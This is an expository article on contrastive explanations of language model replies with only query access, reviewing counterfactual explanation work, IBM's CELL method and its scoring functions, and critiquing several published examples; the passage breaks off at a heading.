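# Contrastive explanations of language model replies using only query access

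## Why a reply without a class label is hard to explain from outside

A contrastive explanation of a language model's reply is a small edit to the prompt, shown together with the different reply that the edited prompt produces. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to accept a job offer and the chatbot advises against it. The explanation might be the same question with a word or two changed, to which the chatbot answers yes. Finding such an edit requires only the ability to send prompts and read replies. The idea comes from earlier work on classifiers, which are programs that sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes. Much of the difficulty in applying it to language models is that their replies have no class label.

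### Explaining a refused loan

A bank's lending program reads an application and outputs one of two labels, approve or refuse. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining a refusal by saying that the bank refused the loan because the applicant earned £30,000, and would have granted it at an income of £45,000. In general, a counterfactual explanation like this one gives the score *p* that the system returned for the actual values of some variables, and other values of those variables for which it would have returned a different score *p′*, with everything else held constant. Ideally the values change as little as possible. The paper borrows a phrase from philosophy for this, the "closest possible world" in which the decision is different.

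There is usually more than one such world. The same applicant might also have got the loan by asking for less money. Wachter and colleagues thought that several different counterfactuals would often help more than the nearest one, because the nearest may involve something the applicant can't change.

The counterfactual also describes the program rather than anyone's creditworthiness. Their example is a person who trusts somebody for being a Capricorn. If the birthday had been different, the person would not have trusted them, so the star sign explains the trust, however silly it is. A lending program can depend on something equally irrelevant, and a counterfactual would expose that dependence without justifying it.

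The proposal was attractive in law and business because the bank could keep its program secret. A modern classifier may contain millions of interacting variables, which a layperson could not follow, and companies have reason to hide them, both to protect trade secrets and to stop applicants from gaming the system. A counterfactual describes how the decision depends on facts outside the program, so the bank can provide one without revealing how the program works.

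### Fact and foil

When a loan applicant asks "Why did you refuse me?", they mean "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?", because approval is the only other outcome. In most why-questions, the alternative is less clear. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people ask why an event P happened rather than some other event Q, even when they leave Q unsaid. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls P the *fact* and Q the *foil*.

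Whether an answer is good depends on the foil. In Miller's example, the question is why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but useless if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because the heat would account for either action.

Lipton's *Making a Difference* makes the same point with a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to stock food may explain why it struck India rather than other countries. On Lipton's account, a contrastive explanation must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. For example, if Smith contracted paresis and Jones did not, Smith's untreated syphilis explains the contrast only if Jones did not also have syphilis. Lipton says we would really like to compare Smith with himself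 in a nearby possible world where he stays healthy, and Jones is a substitute for that other Smith. Nobody can observe that world, but we can come close with a computer program by running it again on an input changed in one place.

Naming a foil also makes explaining easier. To say why a program labeled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to point to the six legs, without mentioning the wings or eyes. Lipton argued that answering "why P rather than not-P?", with every alternative lumped together, amounts to listing all the causes of P. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber disagree that a foil is always present. They hold that some questions come from curiosity about how a fact fits into the world and call for the whole causal chain, so a contrastive explanation would not satisfy the person asking.

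The foil is an alternative *outcome* (approval), whereas the counterfactual in Wachter and colleagues' sense is an alternative *input* (the income of £45,000). According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), researchers often conflate contrastive and counterfactual explanations. The distinction is less clear when there are only two classes, but with three or more, someone has to choose the foil.

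### Minimal edits to a text

As late as 2020, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* described contrastive explanation as a format seldom discussed in natural language processing. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) then applied it to text classifiers in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, with a method usually written MiCE.

One of their classifiers labeled film reviews as positive or negative. One example review praises the characters, the acting and the comic moments, and ends with the score 7/10. MiCE changed the score to 4/10 but kept all the praise, and the label flipped to negative. A reader would suspect that the classifier relied on the score and ignored the rest of the review. Ross and colleagues tested this on the 902 reviews, out of 5,000, where MiCE needed to change at most 5 percent of the words. When the edit aimed at a negative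 label, the words that MiCE removed more often than their frequency would predict included 10/10, 8/10 and 7/10.

MiCE uses two models, the classifier and an "editor", a separate language model that fills in blanks. It first trains the editor by blanking out the words that most influence the classifier and having the editor restore them, given the rest of the text and a class label. MiCE finds these words by computing gradients, which measure how much the classifier's output would change if the numbers representing each word shifted slightly. To search for an edit, MiCE puts the target label in front of the text, blanks out influential words, has the editor fill the gaps, and keeps the candidates that the classifier rates most likely to have the target label. It varies the share of blanked words to keep the edit small and stops at the first candidate that flips the label.

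The flip rate, the share of texts for which the search found a successful edit, was 100 percent on film reviews, 99 percent on newsgroup posts in six topic classes, and between 91.5 and 94.5 percent on multiple-choice reading questions. The average edit changed from about 17 percent of the words on film reviews to a third on reading questions, so the edits on the harder task were "minimal" only in a loose sense. Other edits were also possible. On 76 film reviews that people had also rewritten to reverse the verdict, the human edits were about as small, but MiCE changed only about 30 percent of the words that the people had changed.

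Work on label-flipping edits continues, and in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) the language model itself writes the edit. MiCE, however, depends on a target label and gradients, which a chatbot user may not have. When Ross and colleagues withheld the labels from the editor, the average edit to a film review grew from 17 to 37 percent of the words. When they chose the blanks in training at random instead of using gradients, the flip rate on the reading questions fell from 91.5 to 80 percent.

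### What breaks when the output is free text

*CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024), the main IBM work on explaining chatbot replies in this way, starts from the observation that a language model returns a sequence of words, with no class prediction to explain. The user with the job offer received four paragraphs of advice against it, and changing one word of the question would very likely change some of their wording. If any difference in the reply counts as a flip, nearly every edit succeeds and none explains anything. This is Lipton's "P rather than not-P" again, with every other possible text as the foil.

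So someone has to decide which differences between replies count. The new reply might have to contradict the original, or be less helpful. Either test has to compare the two replies, whereas a classifier's new label can be read on its own. Luss and colleagues base their definition on a score that the user can interpret and that replaces the missing label.

*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) lists four problems, starting with this same one. Two others concern the prompt. Older methods mostly treated the input as an unordered set of features, which loses the structure of a sentence, and the explanation depends on what the method substitutes for the words it removes. The last problem, which is specific to generated output, is that running the system again on the same prompt may produce the change one was looking for.

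The reason lies in how a language model writes. It produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T)

Here p(i) is the probability of token *i*, T is the *temperature*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. Suppose the only possible tokens are "Yes", with a probability of 75 percent at T = 1, and "No", with 25 percent. Lowering T to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 90 and 10 percent, and raising it to 2 changes them to about 63 and 37 percent. As T approaches zero, the software picks the most probable token practically every time. Because the model computes each token's probabilities from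 the text so far, a single unlikely draw near the beginning can change the whole rest of the reply.

This is a serious problem for a search by trial and error. Suppose the chatbot answers the original question "Yes" in three runs out of four, and that ten different edits have no effect on those odds. Someone who got a "Yes" the first time and then tries each edit once has a 94 percent chance of seeing at least one "No" and mistaking one of these edits for the explanation. Lipton's comparison of a case with itself no longer works from single runs, because the same prompt can get different replies. Goethals and colleagues propose asking about the probability of a certain kind of reply instead, which takes many runs per prompt.

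### How much of the model a user can see

Someone with full access to the model could avoid part of this difficulty. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source IBM toolkit for explaining language models and sorts explanation methods by the access they need.

At the highest level of access, the user has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. The user can then compute gradients, as MiCE does, or inspect attention scores, which record how heavily the model draws on each input token when it produces an output token. The toolkit's Token Highlighter uses gradients to rate how important each part of a prompt is to a given reply.

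At the next level down, which Wei and colleagues call "dark-grey-box", the user cannot see the weights but does receive the probabilities of the output tokens. The user can then alter the prompt and compute how probable the original reply has become. Because this measure is graded and does not depend on random sampling, the user can detect an edit that halved the reply's probability even if the model never produced a different reply.

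At the lowest level of access, the user sees only text. Here, *query access*, or black-box access, means this level, although Wei and colleagues also count the level with token probabilities as black-box. Luss and colleagues' method needs only the text.

Anyone can download a model whose developer publishes the weights, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, and have all of this. Customers of a commercial model usually reach it through an API, an interface that accepts prompts and returns replies, and the company decides what else they receive. It keeps the weights private, for much the same reasons that Wachter and colleagues gave for the bank. Token probabilities are no longer always available either, at least at OpenAI. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user quotes an error message saying that the API does not support them for "reasoning models", which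 generate intermediate steps before the answer. A post in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, dates the restriction to o1-preview, the first such model. These users' reports about the GPT-5 generation don't all agree, as one developer did get some probabilities from GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page confirms only that support for such settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models.

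Customers may also be unable to change the temperature. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer tried to set the temperature of the small model gpt-5-nano to 0.1 and received an error message that only the default value of 1 is supported. A customer with this restriction cannot turn down the randomness and, without token probabilities, can estimate how much there is only by sending the same prompt repeatedly.

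## What counts as a contrastive explanation of a generated reply

Luss and colleagues first posted their paper in June 2024 and released a third version in February 2025. They call their method CELL, for Contrastive Explanations for Large Language Models, and they define an explanation as the solution to an optimisation problem:

minimise f(x₀, x), subject to g(x₀, LLM(x₀), LLM(x)) ≥ δ

Here x₀ is the user's prompt, x is an edited version of it, and LLM(x₀) and LLM(x) are the model's replies. The function f measures the distance between the two prompts, for instance as the share of words that differ. The function g computes a score from the original prompt and the two replies, and the new reply counts as different if this score reaches the threshold δ. The problem is to find the x closest to x₀ whose reply counts as different. The user then gets this contrastive prompt and its contrastive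 reply.

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is a question to a language model about the worst part of its job. CELL replaces "worst" with "most important", and the model's reply changes. The explanation is that the model gave its original reply because the question was about the worst part, and would have given the other reply to a question about the most important part. If the model had given the same stock paragraph about its work in both cases, the score would have stayed below the threshold and CELL would have had to look for another edit.

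### Why the score looks at both replies

For a classifier, the constraint needs only the new label, but for free text, the property the user cares about is usually a relation between two replies, such as contradiction. "You should wait a year" contradicts "Take the job now" but not "Take the job next year", so a reader needs both replies to judge whether there is a contradiction.

The original prompt is in the formula because some comparisons also depend on the question. IBM's *CELL for Natural Language Generation*, a worked example in code, gives the small model flan-t5-large the prompt "What are the most popular activities for children for elementary school age?", and the model replies "play dough". CELL finds an edited prompt about the most important foods, and the model's reply changes to "a balanced diet". This is a good answer to the food question, but the scoring function in this run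 measures which reply people would prefer as an answer to the *original* question, and a balanced diet is a worse answer to that than play dough. The score passes the threshold, and the program reports that preference decreased.

This example also shows that the constraint can be easy to satisfy. If an edit changes the topic of a question, the new reply will usually answer the old question poorly, even if the model answers both questions equally well. The user learns that the reply changes with the topic, but very little about why the original reply mentioned play dough.

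The threshold δ matters as much as the score. A trivial rewording passes if δ is very low, and the search has to make larger edits or finds nothing if it is very high. The formula also treats LLM(x) as a single fixed reply, which leaves out randomness.

### The argument that a score is enough

Luss and colleagues say their key insight is that an interpretable score can replace the class label. Some steps in the argument are less secure than others.

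The argument starts from Lipton and Miller's fact and foil. To find a contrastive explanation by editing inputs, one has to be able to recognise the foil. In the case of the refused loan, the class label is needed only to show when an edit has produced the foil, so that the search can stop.

Any score with a threshold can do this job too, because it sorts every new reply into those that count as the foil and those that don't. The language model and the scoring function together act as a classifier with two classes, "still the same kind of reply" and "a different kind of reply". The counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed for the bank apply to this combined program. This step seems certain to be right, because it doesn't depend on what the score measures.

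The remaining assumption is that the user understands how replies are sorted. If people know what "contradicts the original reply" means, an edit that leads to a contradiction answers a question they might ask. An edit that moves a number they can't interpret from 0.2 to 0.5 solves the same optimisation problem but doesn't explain anything to them.

This last premise is weak in practice, because the scoring function is often itself a trained model and may not measure what a word like "preferable" describes. IBM ran the question about children's activities again with a better model, Granite 3.3, which replied "Playing, reading, drawing, sports, and educational games." The edited prompt asked for popular books, and Granite listed "Harry Potter" and "Captain Underpants" before breaking off partway through a third title. The scoring function rated this second reply as the *more* preferable answer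 to the question about activities, even though the first reply answers it better. The two prompts and replies are still a correct record of what Granite does, and a user who reads them can ignore the rating. But the definition uses that rating to decide what counts as an explanation.

### The foil is a kind of reply

In this definition, the user chooses how the alternative reply should differ from the original but doesn't specify the alternative itself. For example, the user can ask for a reply that contradicts the original or one that is worse, and the search returns the first such reply it finds.

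A broad foil gives the search many ways to succeed. A user who wonders about four paragraphs of career advice could hardly write out the four paragraphs they expected instead, and if they did, no small edit would make the model produce exactly that text. A broad foil also lets people ask for an explanation when they have no particular alternative in mind and only want to know what the reply depended on.

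The drawback is that the kind may contain several quite different foils, each with its own explanation. For the play dough question, IBM ran two search procedures on the same model with the same score and threshold. One changed the activities into foods, and the model replied "a balanced diet". The other replaced "for children" with "online", and the model replied "wikihow". Both replies count as less preferable than play dough, but the first edit bears on why the model named an activity and the second on why it named something for children to do at home. The user could have received either explanation for the same question, depending on the search procedure. Similarly, in Miller's example of the opened door, a foil like "some less preferable action" would cover both leaving the door closed and turning on the air conditioning.

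A user who had expected the model to say "football" gets no help from either edit. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues argue that people want to know how the AI's decision differs from their own reasoning, and that explanations that only justify the decision are part of why people's own decisions often don't improve with AI support. If they are right, this lack of help matters, because a generic foil such as "less preferable" takes no account of what the user was thinking.

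The formula allows a narrower foil. A scoring function could measure how close the new reply comes to "football", and the search could look for an edit that raises that score. The edit would answer the user's actual question, but the search might need many more queries or a much larger edit, and it might fail.

### Two senses of "minimal"

Calling an edit minimal can mean that no other successful edit is smaller, as the optimisation problem requires. It can also mean that the edit is *irreducible*, so that undoing any part of it makes it fail.

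If f counts changes, an edit with the fewest changes is always irreducible, since otherwise one could undo the unnecessary changes and get a smaller edit that still works. But an irreducible edit doesn't always have the fewest changes. It might need all five of its changes even though a different edit of one word would also work.

IBM's play dough edits illustrate both failures. The edit about food drops the word "What" and changes "popular activities" to "important foods", which makes three changes in a prompt of twelve words, or 25 percent. Replacing "for children" with "online" takes only two, or 17 percent, and passes the same threshold, so the edit about food did not have the fewest changes. It is probably not irreducible either. The edited prompt begins "are the most important foods", and it's hard to believe that the missing "What" had anything to do with the balanced diet. The listing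 still shows its removal as one of the explanation's two modifications, and a user can't tell from it which of them changed the reply.

Checking that an edit has the fewest possible changes also takes far more queries than checking that it is irreducible, because one must try every smaller edit. If each word in a twelve-word prompt has ten possible replacements, 120 edits replace one word, 6,600 replace two, and 220,000 replace three. Checking that an edit with three changes has the fewest possible therefore takes 6,720 queries, which is too many for most users. Checking that it is irreducible takes only six, one for each smaller combination of the same changes, and most users can manage that. (Undoing the changes one at a time would take three queries, but it could miss a change that works alone and fails in combination with another.) CELL aims to solve the optimisation problem, but it stops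 as soon as an edit passes the threshold, so it guarantees neither property.

Which sense matters depends on what the explanation is for. A short edit is easier to read, but irreducibility is more important if the user wants to know what made the difference. A reducible edit includes a change that had no effect, which the user would mistake for part of the cause.

### Attribution

Contrastive explanations are easy to confuse with *attributions*, which score each part of the input by importance. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the most similar attribution method, MExGen, which is also from IBM and is designed for models that summarise a document or answer questions about it. Like CELL, MExGen can work from text replies alone.

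In the MExGen example, the model is given a short text stating that the singer Beyoncé was born and raised in Houston and rose to fame in the late 1990s. When asked where she was born, the model answers "She was born and raised in Houston". MExGen then deletes parts of the text, queries the model again, and measures how similar each new answer is to the original. Deleting the words about her fame leaves the answer unchanged, with a similarity of 1.0. Deleting "and raised" changes the answer to say that she was born in Houston, and the similarity falls to 0.4. Deleting the whole second sentence leads to a reply that the answer is not in the context, with a similarity of 0.01. MExGen uses many such deletions to work out how much each part contributed.

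The simplest version deletes each part once and scores it by how much the similarity falls. A more elaborate version, C-LIME, deletes a few parts at a time in various combinations, fits a linear model, and uses the coefficients as scores. To use fewer queries on long documents, MExGen scores whole sentences first and then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the top-ranked parts, up to 20 percent of the text, and measuring how far the output moved from the original. With a good ranking, the output should change quickly. On seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, every version of MExGen did better than PartitionSHAP, an established attribution method. The widest gap was on question answering with Llama 3, where the best version scored 57.0 and PartitionSHAP 38.5. MExGen also did better than rankings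 obtained by prompting the models to identify which parts had mattered, but with the large model DeepSeek-V3 on news articles the lead was only 14.1 to 13.5, and the simplest version tied.

They also asked 88 machine-learning practitioners to compare explanations based on text similarity with explanations based on token probabilities. Of these, 57 percent thought the text-only version explained the summary better, against 35 percent for the version with probabilities. That is encouraging for anyone with only query access, but it only shows how people judged the explanations. In the automated tests, the version with probabilities did best across different ways of measuring the change, and the team recommends using probabilities where they are available. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses them when it applies MExGen to three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

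For the question about the worst part of the job, an attribution might give "worst" the highest score. The user would know that the word mattered, but not what to write instead or what the model would say in response. MExGen collects the altered replies, but reduces them to one number for each part of the text. Any departure from the original reply lowers the similarity, so the implicit foil is every other reply at once. CELL's output is narrower, since it covers only the words that the edit changed and doesn't show how important the rest are.

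### One word rather than another

Attributions can also have a foil. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) asked why a model chose one next token instead of another. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary attribution tends to give most of the credit to "from", the last word of the prompt. "From" does require a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would fit just as well. The contrastive explanation highlighted "dog" when the foil was "crying", and "stop" when the foil was "walking".

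One of their three methods erases a word and compares what happens to the two candidates. If q is the model's score for a token, y the token it chose, y′ the foil, and x₋ᵢ the prompt without word *i*, the importance of that word is

[q(y | x) − q(y | x₋ᵢ)] − [q(y′ | x) − q(y′ | x₋ᵢ)]

As an invented example, suppose "barking" scores 9 and "crying" scores 6. Without "from", they score 4 and 1. Both have lost 5 points, so the importance of "from" is zero, even though both scores depend on it. Without "dog", they score 5 and 6. "Barking" has lost 4 points and "crying" none, so the importance of "dog" is 4. The subtraction removes whatever supports both candidates equally, much as Lipton disregards causes that the fact and the foil share.

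The other two methods use gradients of the difference between the two scores instead of erasure. They take less compute but require the model's weights. Erasure needs only the token scores, but query access doesn't provide those either.

Yin and Neubig checked the explanations against sentences in which a known word determines the grammatically correct choice. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" is the reason for "themselves" rather than the foil, "herself". They scored each method by how high it ranked that word, with 1 meaning that it always came first. For the model GPT-Neo, adding the foil raised the erasure method's score from 0.64 to 0.71, while random rankings scored 0.59. The improvement was modest, and where GPT-2 had picked the wrong word, it was unclear whether the foil helped at all. In a separate test, contrastive explanations made ten graduate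 students significantly better at predicting which of two words GPT-2 would choose.

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) objected in *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* that gradients give a linear approximation of the model, which can be badly wrong when the model has many layers. Their method also explains why the model produced one token rather than another, but it reads the model's internal states at each word of the prompt, so it is even less accessible to someone who sees only text.

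Yin and Neubig distinguish contrastive explanations from counterfactual ones, but CELL's explanations are both, since they have a foil and change the input. Yin and Neubig warned that counterfactual methods could become intractable with long inputs and many possible foils, since a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. A reply of 200 tokens involves 200 such choices, and explaining each one separately would not explain why the model advised against the job. CELL avoids this problem by scoring the whole reply at once, which is possible because its foil is a kind of reply.

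### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model go wrong. For example, a spam filter might block a message that offers "free pills" but let it through when the sender writes "fr3e pills". The sender has looked for the smallest change to the input that changes the output. Finding a contrastive explanation is nearly the same optimisation problem, and Luss and colleagues acknowledge the similarity.

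The difference lies mostly in what the edit is supposed to preserve. The spammer needs the message to mean the same to its readers, so that the new output is a mistake. An edit used for an explanation can change the meaning. If it turns a question about the most important part of a job into one about the worst part, the model makes no error by answering differently. But the user must be able to understand the edit. Adding a string of random characters to the end of the prompt might push the score over the threshold with very few changes, but the user would learn only that the model is fragile.

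The formula alone does not exclude such strings. CELL avoids most of them because the replacement words come from a separate language model that tends to write ordinary English. But an edit that looks like an attack can still explain something. If the filter passes "fr3e" and blocks "free", it depends on the spelling of that word, which whoever runs the filter would want to know.

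## Scoring functions that decide when a reply has changed

The definition does not specify the scoring function g. Luss and colleagues use three scores for single prompts, which measure preference, contradiction and similarity of wording, and other scores for conversations. IBM's ICX360 toolkit, released in November 2025, adds a score based on entailment. Nearly all of these scores come from a second trained model, whose mistakes can affect the explanation.

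### Preference

The preference score comes from SteamSHP, a model that Stanford researchers trained to predict which of two replies people will find more helpful. The input is a post, a response A and a response B, followed by the question of which is better, and the model outputs the letter A or B. Luss and colleagues normalise its scores for the two replies so that they act as probabilities, then subtract one from the other:

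preference score = P(original reply) − P(new reply)

Suppose an edit to the question about the job offer leads to a vaguer reply. If SteamSHP gives the original reply 0.80 and the vaguer one 0.20, the score is 0.60.

SteamSHP was trained on two collections of human preferences. One, published by the AI company Anthropic, consists of people's judgements of which chatbot reply was more helpful. The other comes from votes in 18 Reddit communities, on subjects such as cooking and the law. Nobody asked these voters to compare two comments, so their preferences are inferred from the comments' scores and timing. According to a description on HackMD, a comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later but has a higher score. If the higher-scoring comment came first, it may have had more readers. According to Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-Large*, the documentation for the smaller of the model's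 two versions, the team trained only on Reddit pairs in which one comment had at least twice the score of the other.

Reddit votes don't always favor the reply a user would call helpful. In an example from SteamSHP's documentation, someone who received 50 pounds of limes instead of 5 asks what to do with them. SteamSHP picks the response "Lime marmalade lol" over one that suggests freezing the juice and zest in small quantities.

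On pairs not seen in training, the smaller version agreed with the human choice 72.0 percent of the time, ranging from 67 percent on baking questions to 82 percent on social science. ATYUN's *SteamSHP flan t5 xl* gives 72.8 percent for the larger version, which Luss and colleagues used. Guessing would be right half the time. The model is wrong on more than one pair in four, though people probably disagree among themselves on some of these pairs.

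The upload history of Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-flan-t5-xl* (2023) dates the larger version to February 2023, but its age may not be the main problem. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) tested ten language models on Anthropic's data. Without extra help, all ten scored below 0.74 on ROC AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Adding explicit information about each reply, such as its length, its toxicity and whether it was a refusal, raised the best score to 0.84, which still leaves many pairs in the wrong order.

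Even a correct preference score is hard to interpret, because it combines many qualities. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training language models with human feedback, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the qualities that a preference model compresses into one number. A user can't tell from a score of 0.60 which of them changed. The score is also relative, since the chosen answer in preference data is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be correct or all of them wrong, as the RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains.

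SteamSHP accepts at most 512 tokens, fewer than about 400 English words, for the post and both replies together, so two versions of the four-paragraph career advice might not fit. The documentation recommends shortening the post first, so for a question about a long document, the model would compare two answers with most of the document missing.

Stanford NLP also warns against using SteamSHP for ethical judgements, and notes that the Reddit voters whose preferences the score measures don't represent the wider population. Luss and colleagues applied SteamSHP to prompts from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a benchmark for ethical dialogue. Choosing the more helpful reply is difficult to separate from making an ethical judgement for a prompt about whom in history one would kill, though the two aren't quite the same.

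### Contradiction

A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two texts and estimates how likely it is that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. "The shop is open all night" entails "The shop is open at midnight" and contradicts "The shop closes at nine". It is neutral towards "The shop sells milk". Luss and colleagues compute

contradiction score = p₂ − p₁

where p₂ is the probability that the new reply contradicts the original one, and p₁ is the probability that the original reply contradicts *itself*.

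Luss and colleagues include p₁ as a reference point. It should be close to zero with a good NLI model, but it matters when the original reply argues both sides. Suppose the chatbot gives reasons for and against taking the job, and the NLI model assigns a probability of 0.30 that this reply contradicts itself. If p₂ is 0.55 after an edit, the score is only 0.25, because over half of the apparent conflict was already in the original reply. If the original reply was a plain "Don't take it", with a p₁ of 0.02, the same p₂ gives a score of 0.53.

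IBM's *API reference* for ICX360 marks both prompts as unused inputs to the contradiction score, so the NLI model receives only the two replies, not the questions they answer. "Yes, it is" and "No, it isn't" look contradictory even if the first answers "Is it raining?" and the second "Is it snowing?". The search can easily produce such pairs because it changes the question.

The first version of the CELL paper (June 2024) contains an example of a related problem. Luss and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 2 which tips poor people can give to rich people to keep them from going broke. The reply was that wealthy individuals should live below their means, diversify their investments and take a long-term view. CELL then changed "rich" to "other" and "can give" to "can share with", and the new advice was to put needs before wants, create a budget and build an emergency fund. The paper presents the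 second reply as contradicting the first, based on the NLI model's score.

It's hard to see why these two pieces of advice would count as contradictory. Advice is contradictory if following one piece means going against the other, but anyone could follow both of these, since making a budget is a common way of living below one's means. The replies differ in whom the advice was for, as the paper's own summary of the explanation states: asked about other people, the model would have given financial advice for the average person. This summary is accurate and useful, but a user who had asked for an edit that makes the model contradict itself would not have received one.

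The 2024 paper gives three more examples of supposed contradictions from the same model:

- Asked about the best part of its life, Llama said that its greatest joy was watching its children grow. Asked about the most interesting thing, it said that it was just an AI and had no life. This is a real contradiction, and a revealing one.
- Asked whom it would kill and save from any time in history, Llama said it would kill Hitler. When CELL replaced "kill" with "go back", it said it would save its great-grandmother. One person could say both.
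- Asked what it liked about itself, Llama named its resilience. Asked what it *knew* about itself, it said that it tended to be too self-critical. There is some tension here, but plenty of resilient people are hard on themselves.

Only one of the four printed examples is a clear contradiction. Four cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but published examples aren't usually the worst ones. One possible cause is that NLI models learn largely from pairs of short sentences about a single scene, where a different description often does count as a contradiction. In the 2025 version, Luss and colleagues used a different NLI model, which might score these pairs differently.

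### Entailment

The toolkit's fourth score also uses an NLI model but compares each reply with the original *prompt*. Wei and colleagues say it measures whether the new reply is "no longer entailed by the original prompt". IBM's documentation describes a more general calculation. The program finds the most likely relation between the prompt and the original reply (entailment, contradiction or neither), then measures how much the probability of that relation changes when the new reply replaces the original.

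An entailment score works well if the prompt contains the facts. Suppose the prompt includes a notice that the library closes at five and asks for the closing time. The original reply, "It closes at five", might have an entailment probability of 0.92. If an edit to the notice makes the model answer "It closes at eight", the probability could fall to 0.04, a change of 0.88.

However, most questions to a chatbot, such as "Should I accept this job offer?", don't entail any answer. The NLI model would probably label both the original "No" and a new "Yes" as neutral, with probabilities of perhaps 0.90 and 0.88. The difference is only 0.02, so the score would not detect that the advice had reversed.

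The documentation also makes it easy to choose the wrong score. It describes four scoring classes but lists only the names "shp", "nli" and "bleu" for use with CELL. Someone who chose "nli" to find contradictions would presumably get the entailment score.

### Similarity of wording

For summaries, Luss and colleagues combine two measurements of similarity:

summary score = 0.2a + 0.8(1 − b)

Here a is the BLEU similarity of the two prompts and b is that of the two replies. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, scores the overlap in words and short word sequences between two texts from 0 to 1. The summary score is high if the summary changes a lot while the document changes little. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, the score is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.88. An unedited document with an unchanged summary gets 0.2, and a completely different document with a completely different summary gets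 0.8. A threshold above 0.8 would force the search to keep some of the original wording.

Unlike the other scores, this one uses no trained model, and anyone can check it by hand. Its weakness is that it compares words rather than meaning. Suppose the original summary is "The court upheld the ban on Friday" and an edit produces "The court lifted the ban on Friday". The meaning is reversed, but six of the seven words are the same, and the standard formula, which averages over sequences of one to four words, gives a BLEU of about 0.49. Suppose another edit produces "On Friday, judges left the prohibition in place". This means the same as the original but shares no sequence of three words with it, so the BLEU is 0. If a is 0.95 in both cases, the reversal scores 0.60 and the paraphrase 0.99.

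A user who wants to know what the summary's content depends on would need the opposite ranking. The score better suits someone who wants to know how stable the wording is. Wei and colleagues describe it in roughly these terms, as a choice for users who want minimal changes that produce very different replies.

### Conversations

Luss and colleagues also explain single turns in a conversation, scoring six qualities: quantity, quality, relevance, manner, benevolence and transparency. The first four come from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that speakers in a cooperative conversation try to say enough, tell the truth, stay on topic and be clear. Several of the six have narrower parts, such as helpfulness under relevance and harm under benevolence.

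To score a reply, Luss and colleagues give Mixtral, an open language model from Mistral, a rubric containing a requirement, a definition of "yes" and "no", and two examples of each. The helpfulness rubric requires the reply to address the other person's statements directly and relevantly. If a user says "I'm not feeling well", sympathy and a question about the symptoms count as a yes, and "Oh dear" counts as a no. Under the harm rubric, "You should know this. It's Paris" is a no because it is rude. They query Mixtral several times about each reply and average the results. If it answered "yes" nine times out of ten for the original reply and three out of ten for the new one, the score would fall from 0.9 to 0.3.

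The search may change only what the assistant said earlier. The explanation then shows what the assistant could have said differently to get a better or worse reply later. Luss and colleagues suggest using such pairs as training data.

In one conversation, a user says their roommate is having a mental breakdown and asks what to do. The assistant asks whether the roommate is harming themselves or others, and the user replies "Yes. It's very serious." The assistant then advises calling emergency services immediately. CELL changes the assistant's question to "Are they talking about themselves or someone else?" The user's answer stays the same, but the assistant now recommends offering support, encouraging professional help and trying a mental health hotline.

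Luss and colleagues present this as a case in which harm increases. That is reasonable if we read the new reply as an answer to the original conversation, in which someone may be in danger. But nobody mentions self-harm in the edited conversation, and suggesting a hotline there is sensible advice. The rating therefore depends on which conversation the judge is given, and a user who saw only "harm increased" might wrongly conclude that the edit had made the assistant careless.

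In another example, the rating is doubtful. A user asks for the average salary in the United States, and the assistant gives the *median* salary for 2018. The user asks whether that is higher than in 2017, and the assistant answers that the median was slightly lower than in 2017, "at $57,617". CELL changes "median" to "average" in the assistant's first turn, and the assistant then answers that the average salary was slightly lower than in 2017. The paper presents this as a fall in helpfulness, on the grounds that the new reply answers a different question, but the user had originally asked about the average. The new reply omits the dollar figure, which might justify a lower rating, but the paper does not give that reason.

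Querying Mixtral several times reduces the effect of chance on the average, but it can't correct a mistake that Mixtral makes every time. Luss and colleagues don't report comparing Mixtral's labels with human ones.

### Direction

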